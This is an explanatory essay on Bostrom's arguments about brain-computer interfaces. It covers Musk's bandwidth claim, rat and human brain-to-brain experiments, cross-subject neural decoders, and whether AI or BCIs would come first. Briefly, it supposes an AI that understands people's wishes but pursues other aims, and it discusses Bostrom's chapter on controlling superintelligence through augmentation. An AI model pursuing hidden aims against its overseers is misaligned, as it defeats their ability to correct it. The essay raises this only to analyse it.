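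### Musk's argument about output

Elon Musk thinks slow output is the problem. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was a high-bandwidth interface that would make people "symbiotic with AI". He said the obstacle was that "you just can't communicate through your fingers".

Musk repeated the argument on September 23, 2026, in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that he put the peak human rate at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. He said that for such a machine, talking with a person would be like a person talking with a tree, and that this would be a problem even if the AI were friendly and wanted to serve people. He concluded that anything that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines, meaning how well the machines'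 actions fit what people want. He also admitted that present implants are far from the interface he envisions.

Bostrom's figure for the retina concerns input, so it doesn't show whether slow output limits human thought. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and the eye can take in roughly 250,000 times as much. A microphone is an alternative to an implant that reads words the user could have spoken aloud, but Musk hopes for an implant that reads thoughts faster than anyone could speak them. Bostrom has to rely on a separate argument against that hope, that thoughts have no common format outside language.

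So much depends on whether people have thoughts waiting that their mouths and fingers are too slow to express. Zheng and Meister think they don't, and call the belief that they do "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes it feel as though all of them were present at once, though they come one at a time. Their evidence includes the speedcubers, who spend about as long studying the cube as solving it. If the hands were the bottleneck, the solving should take much longer than the studying. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and that he could just as well use a telephone.

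This is the same point Bostrom made with his microphone example, now supported by measurements, though their passage on Musk doesn't mention him. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, also without citing Bostrom. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, separates what an implant can record, what a decoder can extract from the recording and what the user means to express. More electrodes increase the amount recorded and at first help with the other two, by reducing errors and letting the decoder guess words early. After that, users still have to choose what they want to say and confirm that the machine got it right, which takes time however good the implant is. Harrell's system already includes the confirmation step. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes how he rates each sentence and corrects mistakes with a cursor.

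Jiang's distinction also helps interpret claims about hardware. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant, based on tests in sheep. This figure measures how much information the device can transmit. Sheep don't use language, so the tests can't show how quickly a person could express thoughts through the implant.

Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister about the main question. All the existing measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out faster thought inside. Implants could eventually test this. If users of an inner-speech decoder regularly produced sensible, unrehearsed sentences much faster than anyone can talk, that would support Musk's view, and Bostrom's comparison with a microphone would fail. So far the fastest decoders run at about half the speed of speech.

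Musk's conclusion about alignment would be doubtful even then. By his own numbers, computers communicate at least ten billion times faster than people. An implant that made people ten times faster would still leave computers at least a billion times faster, and people would still seem like trees to the machine. The size of the gap matters less if people only need to make their wishes clear, and an AI that is good at guessing what they mean needs few words. A faster channel would help people correct such an AI sooner, but it would not make an AI obey if it understood their wishes and had other aims.

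## Sending thoughts between brains, and why AI would come first

An implant could outdo speech only if it carried thoughts in some form other than words. On pages 46 and 47, Bostrom considers the most ambitious version of this idea, a link through which one person could "download" concepts, or a whole field of expertise, from another person's brain. Computers can copy a library of millions of books in seconds, but Bostrom thinks that expecting something similar of brains rests on a mistaken picture of how brains store information, and he raises two objections.

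One obstacle to sending thoughts between brains is that brains don't store information in a standard format. Two computers can exchange a document because both follow the same rules for encoding it. In a brain, the neurons that represent a concept depend on the person's experiences, genes and chance biological events, and the representation probably spreads over large, overlapping regions. No simple table could match the neurons of one brain with those of another. The sender therefore has to break a thought into symbols that the receiver interprets in the same way, and language already does this. Bostrom allows some exceptions in endnote 74, mainly in the early stages of sensory processing. In the primary visual cortex, for example, neighboring groups of neurons respond to neighboring parts of the retina.

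His other objection is that a machine translating between the brains would have to read the sender's neurons and produce a pattern with the same meaning in the receiver's brain, in real time and perhaps across billions of neurons. Bostrom thinks this is probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. He adds that understanding the brain well enough to build the translator would seem to lead directly to neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without copying a particular brain.

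### What brain-to-brain experiments have sent

The first well-known link between two brains joined two rats. In *A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013), an "encoder" rat chose between two options while electrodes recorded from its cortex. A computer sent samples of this activity as electrical pulses to the matching area of a "decoder" rat, which had no other clue to the right answer. The decoder rat chose correctly about 62% of the time, according to Discover's *rat brains wired to communicate at a distance*, even when one rat was in North Carolina and the other in Brazil. Without the link, decoder rats did no better than chance (*When "I" becomes "We"*).

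The link worked but carried very little information. If both kinds of error are equally common, a 62% success rate on a two-way choice conveys about 0.04 bits per trial, so the rats would need about 24 trials to communicate the equivalent of one reliable yes or no. The decoder rat also had to learn what the pulses meant, which is more like learning a signal than receiving a thought.

A second rat experiment is harder for Bostrom to dismiss. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) used the method behind the memory prosthesis to deliver one rat's pattern of hippocampal activity to another. Six "donor" rats had learned to remember a lever through a long delay, while five "recipient" rats had learned the task only with gaps of up to three seconds. A donor and a recipient pressed the same lever at about the same time, and whenever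 the donor's hippocampus produced an especially clear pattern, the device stimulated the recipient's hippocampus with it. The recipients then faced delays of 8 to 16 seconds for the first time. They did significantly better with the donor's pattern than without it, though worse than fully trained rats.

Stimulation based on the recipients' own activity did not help, and neither did scrambled patterns or pulses that arrived three seconds late. When two donors took turns with the same recipient, their patterns were very similar and helped about equally. This suggests that rat brains share more of their coding than Bostrom's account would suggest, at least for something as simple as "left lever". But the recipient had just pressed that lever itself, so the donor's pattern only helped it remember something it already knew.

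Experiments on people have avoided surgery, which limits them to cruder signals. Rao and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, detected when a sender imagined moving a hand, then used a magnetic pulse over the receiver's motor cortex to make the receiver's hand move. They had a good reason for wanting more than language, because a surgeon or violinist can't tell a beginner exactly how to move the fingers when much of that skill never reaches consciousness. This is a gap in Bostrom's claim that language is enough. Their device did not fill that gap, because it transmitted only when to move, and the receiver acquired no skill.

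Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The procedure was much less like telepathy than that makes it sound:

1. A computer turned each word into 20 bits, repeated them seven times to guard against errors, and scrambled the resulting 140 bits.
2. A screen showed the sender one bit at a time. The sender imagined moving the hands for a 1 or the feet for a 0, and EEG detected the difference.
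3. The computer emailed each bit to Strasbourg, where a robot held a magnetic coil against the receiver's head. In one position the coil made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant 1. In the other it produced no flash, which meant 0.
4. The receiver said aloud whether there had been a flash. Unscrambling the bits and taking a majority vote among the seven copies recovered the word.

The link ran at two bits a minute, so a four-letter word took about 70 minutes. Neither person had to think of a greeting. *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* notes that the flashes could become words only through a code arranged in advance. Such a code is the shared convention Bostrom says communication needs, and this one was much slower than speech.

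Later systems connected more people but sent hardly any more information. In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), two senders watched a game resembling Tetris and told a third player, who couldn't see the bottom of the screen, whether to rotate a block. They answered by looking at one of two flashing lights, and the receiver again saw a flash or no flash. Five groups of three averaged 81% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's answers, and the receivers learned to trust the other. Even the reliable senders conveyed only about a third of a bit per decision.

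*Direct Communication Between Brains* (2021), a systematic review, found that the applications still sent only binary information. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025), a person used EEG to steer two mice with eight commands, all combinations of left and right turns. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026) surveyed communication between human brains, and its examples were still Grau's experiment and BrainNet. Nobody appears to have sent a concept from one human brain to another without first reducing it to an agreed signal.

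### Could two brains learn to understand each other?

These experiments test links with very few channels, but Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that a link with millions of channels wouldn't need a translator. Their model is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it, the halves seem to act as two minds with separate knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola infer that connecting two people's brains in a similar way could produce a single mind with access to both sets of memories.

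They give an example of what this might achieve that talking can't. An economist and a physicist might each know half of an important connection between their fields. To discover it in conversation, one of them would first have to realize that their half was worth explaining. If their minds were merged, they might notice the connection without having to explain anything. Bostrom's suggestion of sending the information to the eyes instead is less convincing here, since nobody would know which information to display. But a computer that knew both fields could look for the connection without anyone having surgery.

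The case depends on how well the brain adapts. Sotala and Valpola think most of the cortex uses variations of one general algorithm, which can learn to process almost any kind of signal. When researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes into the hearing area of young animals, that area developed visual representations. Mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment gained a new form of color vision. Rats with electrodes in the motor and visual cortex learned to adjust their motor signals using feedback sent to the visual cortex.

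This evidence makes it plausible that a brain could learn to use a new connection, but it does not show that two adult brains could learn each other's concepts. The halves of one brain develop together, share a body and have the same experiences, whereas two strangers have spent decades forming their concepts separately. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the cortex loses much of its flexibility as it matures. They also estimate that merging minds would take at least millions of connections, and the human implant they cite had 96 electrodes. They call the remaining problem one of "scaling up and improving current techniques", but increasing the number of connections at least ten-thousandfold could easily raise problems of a different kind.

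Their preferred design is an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually learn to work with the rest of it. Two people could then connect their exocortices instead of their brains. To build one, engineers would have to know the general cortical algorithm well enough to run it on a machine, and a machine running that algorithm would be a form of neuromorphic AI. The exocortex would therefore remove the need for Bostrom's translator, but it supports his view that AI would come first. Only connecting two brains directly would avoid needing either the translator or AI, and that approach relies most heavily on the flexibility that adult brains have partly lost.

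### Decoders that work on more than one person

Researchers can also get around the lack of a common format by using machine learning to find the correspondence between brains, instead of waiting for the brains to adapt. The clearest example is *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2024), which used functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity.

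The researchers wanted to convert one person's brain activity into the activity another person would have had when looking at the same picture. Their method did not need both people to see the same pictures, as the obvious approach of matching their scans would. They already had a decoder that could read picture content from the second person's scans. They passed the first person's scans through a converter and then through that decoder, and adjusted the converter until the decoder's output matched the content of the picture the first person had seen. The trained converter also worked on new pictures, well enough to reconstruct images from the converted activity. The researchers studied 68 pairs of people and used 48 of those pairs to test conversion between different laboratories' scanners.

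This is strong evidence against one reading of Bostrom's first objection. Brains may each have their own code, but software can learn to convert between them without anyone having to explain how the codes work. Bostrom wrote only that no *simple* mapping exists, so the result doesn't contradict him directly. The result also concerns vision, where he expected partial exceptions, and each point in such a scan averages over a very large number of neurons.

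The converter learned which patterns were equivalent because the researchers could check its output against the pictures, but they would have no picture to check for a private thought about justice or topology. They could ask people to describe such thoughts and use the descriptions instead, but the system would then learn only what people can put into words. It would be a faster form of language, without the wordless transfer that makes downloading attractive.

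Results for speech are mixed. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that newer neural networks have brought significant progress in transferring decoders between people with implants, even though the electrodes sit in different places. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that shared representations have begun to reduce the need to train a separate decoder for every recording. But it cites controlled studies in which part of the apparent transfer came from familiar test material or from the decoder's bias toward likely output. It is still unclear how reliably the gains hold for new users.

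Transfer is weaker without implants. *MEG-to-MEG Transfer Learning and Cross-Task Speech/Silence Detection with Limited Data* (2026) used magnetic recordings from outside the head and tried only to tell speech from silence. Training first on a separate set of recordings raised scores for 16 of 18 people when they were speaking, but by a few percent at most, and one person's score fell by 13.3%. The usual task in research on heard speech is to identify which of several clips someone was listening to. *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) says existing methods do little to make the representations consistent between people.

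Decoding imagined speech is the closest to transferring thoughts. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) trained decoders on each participant in three public datasets and tested them on every other participant. None of the 482 pairings gave a statistically significant result after correction, and average accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of chance. Decoders did slightly better than chance on the person they were trained on. EEG is so blurred that the failure across people may be due more to poor recordings than to differences between brains, so the same test with implants would be much more informative.

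### Does a translator need human-level AI?

Bostrom makes two claims in his second objection, and the learned decoders affect them differently. His claim that building the translator would take a detailed, multilevel understanding of neural computation now looks too strong. The speech decoders described earlier turn neural activity into sentences, although no one can fully explain the code they read. If the same approach works for more abstract thoughts, engineers could build a translator without gaining the knowledge that Bostrom thought would let them build neuromorphic AI.

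The claim that the problem is AI-complete doesn't depend on human understanding. A machine that could translate any thought would have to preserve the meaning of a legal argument, a half-finished proof or a joke, and it is hard to see how it could do so without itself representing those meanings. A machine that could do that for everything people think about would already have much of what makes up general intelligence.

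Judging a problem to be "AI-complete" can be a mistake, though. Researchers used to describe translation between human languages as AI-complete, yet software became useful at it long before machines matched people's general intelligence. A thought translator might likewise become useful while still making mistakes that no human would make. An important weakness of this comparison is that translation software learned from enormous quantities of text, while no similar collection of recorded thoughts exists. People would have to produce one with electrodes in their heads.

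Progress has also been almost entirely in reading brain activity. The picture converter calculated what another person's brain activity would look like, but it did not produce that activity in anyone's brain. To learn to write thoughts, a system would have to stimulate many neurons, find out what the person experienced and try again, and it would have to repeat this process for each new user. For the sake of argument, Bostrom sets aside the task of reading and writing billions of neurons as a separate engineering problem, but it may be the bigger obstacle.

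Bostrom's conclusion holds up better than his reason for it. Translating thoughts between brains may not require people to understand the brain, but the alternative is for a very capable AI to learn the translation. Either way, advanced AI would probably arrive before the full version of the interface, though limited versions could come sooner.

### The order of arrival

Bostrom writes on page 50 that true superintelligence "might plausibly first be attained via the AI path", but adds that fundamental uncertainties make the length of that path hard to judge. He gives whole brain emulation some chance of being faster. He ranks BCIs behind AI because a sufficiently powerful interface would itself need human-level AI.

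Chapter 4 adds an argument about speed. On page 65 Bostrom describes how fast a system's intelligence grows with a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom offers the formula as a qualitative guide, since nobody has units for either quantity. If recalcitrance fell by a factor of 100, the same effort would produce progress 100 times as fast.

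Bostrom thinks recalcitrance for BCIs starts out very high (p. 67). It "might plummet" if implants somehow became easy to insert and to integrate with the cortex, which he considers unlikely. After that, improving the combined system would be about as hard as improving an AI or an emulation, because most of its intelligence would eventually be in the computer. This makes his position less dismissive than chapter 2 suggests. He accepts that the BCI path could suddenly become fast, though progress would then come mostly from improving the AI.

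On page 83, Bostrom adds that achieving superintelligence through BCIs, "if doable at all", would probably take many inventions and tests, and would therefore need the support of a whole industry or a well-funded national program. He thinks AI might also need a large program, but that a small group, or even a lone programmer, might conceivably succeed.

As of December 2026, Bostrom's forecast that AI would lead to superintelligence before BCIs looks good. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while BCIs are still experimental treatments for a small number of patients. Neither technology has clearly produced superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so his forecast has not yet been confirmed.

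The outcome so far is weaker evidence about whether his reasons were correct. AI advanced mainly through large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, not because someone trying to connect two brains discovered how thinking works. The leading systems came from companies with enormous budgets rather than from a lone programmer. Far more money and talent have gone into AI than into BCIs, so in his formula's terms, AI's lead could reflect greater optimization power as well as lower recalcitrance.

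A high-capacity interface may still be possible. Bostrom writes on page 58 that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so a superintelligent AI might design the brain interface that humans could not. His later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is consistent with AI coming first. In it, he asks what would give human lives purpose once machines could do all useful work, and he treats the ability to reshape one's own mind as something a technologically mature civilization might have.

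### Starting from human values

In chapter 9, which is about how to control a superintelligence, Bostrom addresses whether it would be safer for BCIs to come before AI. One method, called augmentation, is to take a mind that already has acceptable motives and make it more intelligent (p. 142). Unlike an AI built from scratch, a person with an implant has such motives to preserve. Bostrom lists BCIs among the paths where augmentation might work, and says the method becomes more attractive the less hope one has for the others.

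Bostrom's main worry is that a huge increase in intelligence could corrupt human motivation, which evolved haphazardly and is poorly understood. His examples come from other paths. A flawed emulation might preserve someone's intellect but lose part of their personality, and biological enhancement might subtly alter what people want. He gives no example for BCIs, but his remark in chapter 4 suggests a serious one. If most of the combined system's intelligence ends up in the computer, the human values are in the smaller part. The builders would still have to make the computer serve those values, which is much the same problem they would face with an AI alone.

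Augmentation doesn't apply if AI reaches superintelligence first (p. 143), and no improvement to the method can change that. Bostrom still thinks it is worth judging how well augmentation would work, because people may have some influence over which technology arrives first.

Bostrom did favor making humans smarter, but for a different reason than Musk. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that perhaps the most attractive path would be to enhance human biological cognition before building superintelligent machines. He meant genetic engineering, along with better institutions, and did not mention implants. He wrote that such enhancement would not let people "keep up with the machines", because machine hardware has far higher limits than any biological brain. It would bring forward the day when machines overtake humans, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer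 science. He still thought it would be better on balance, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.
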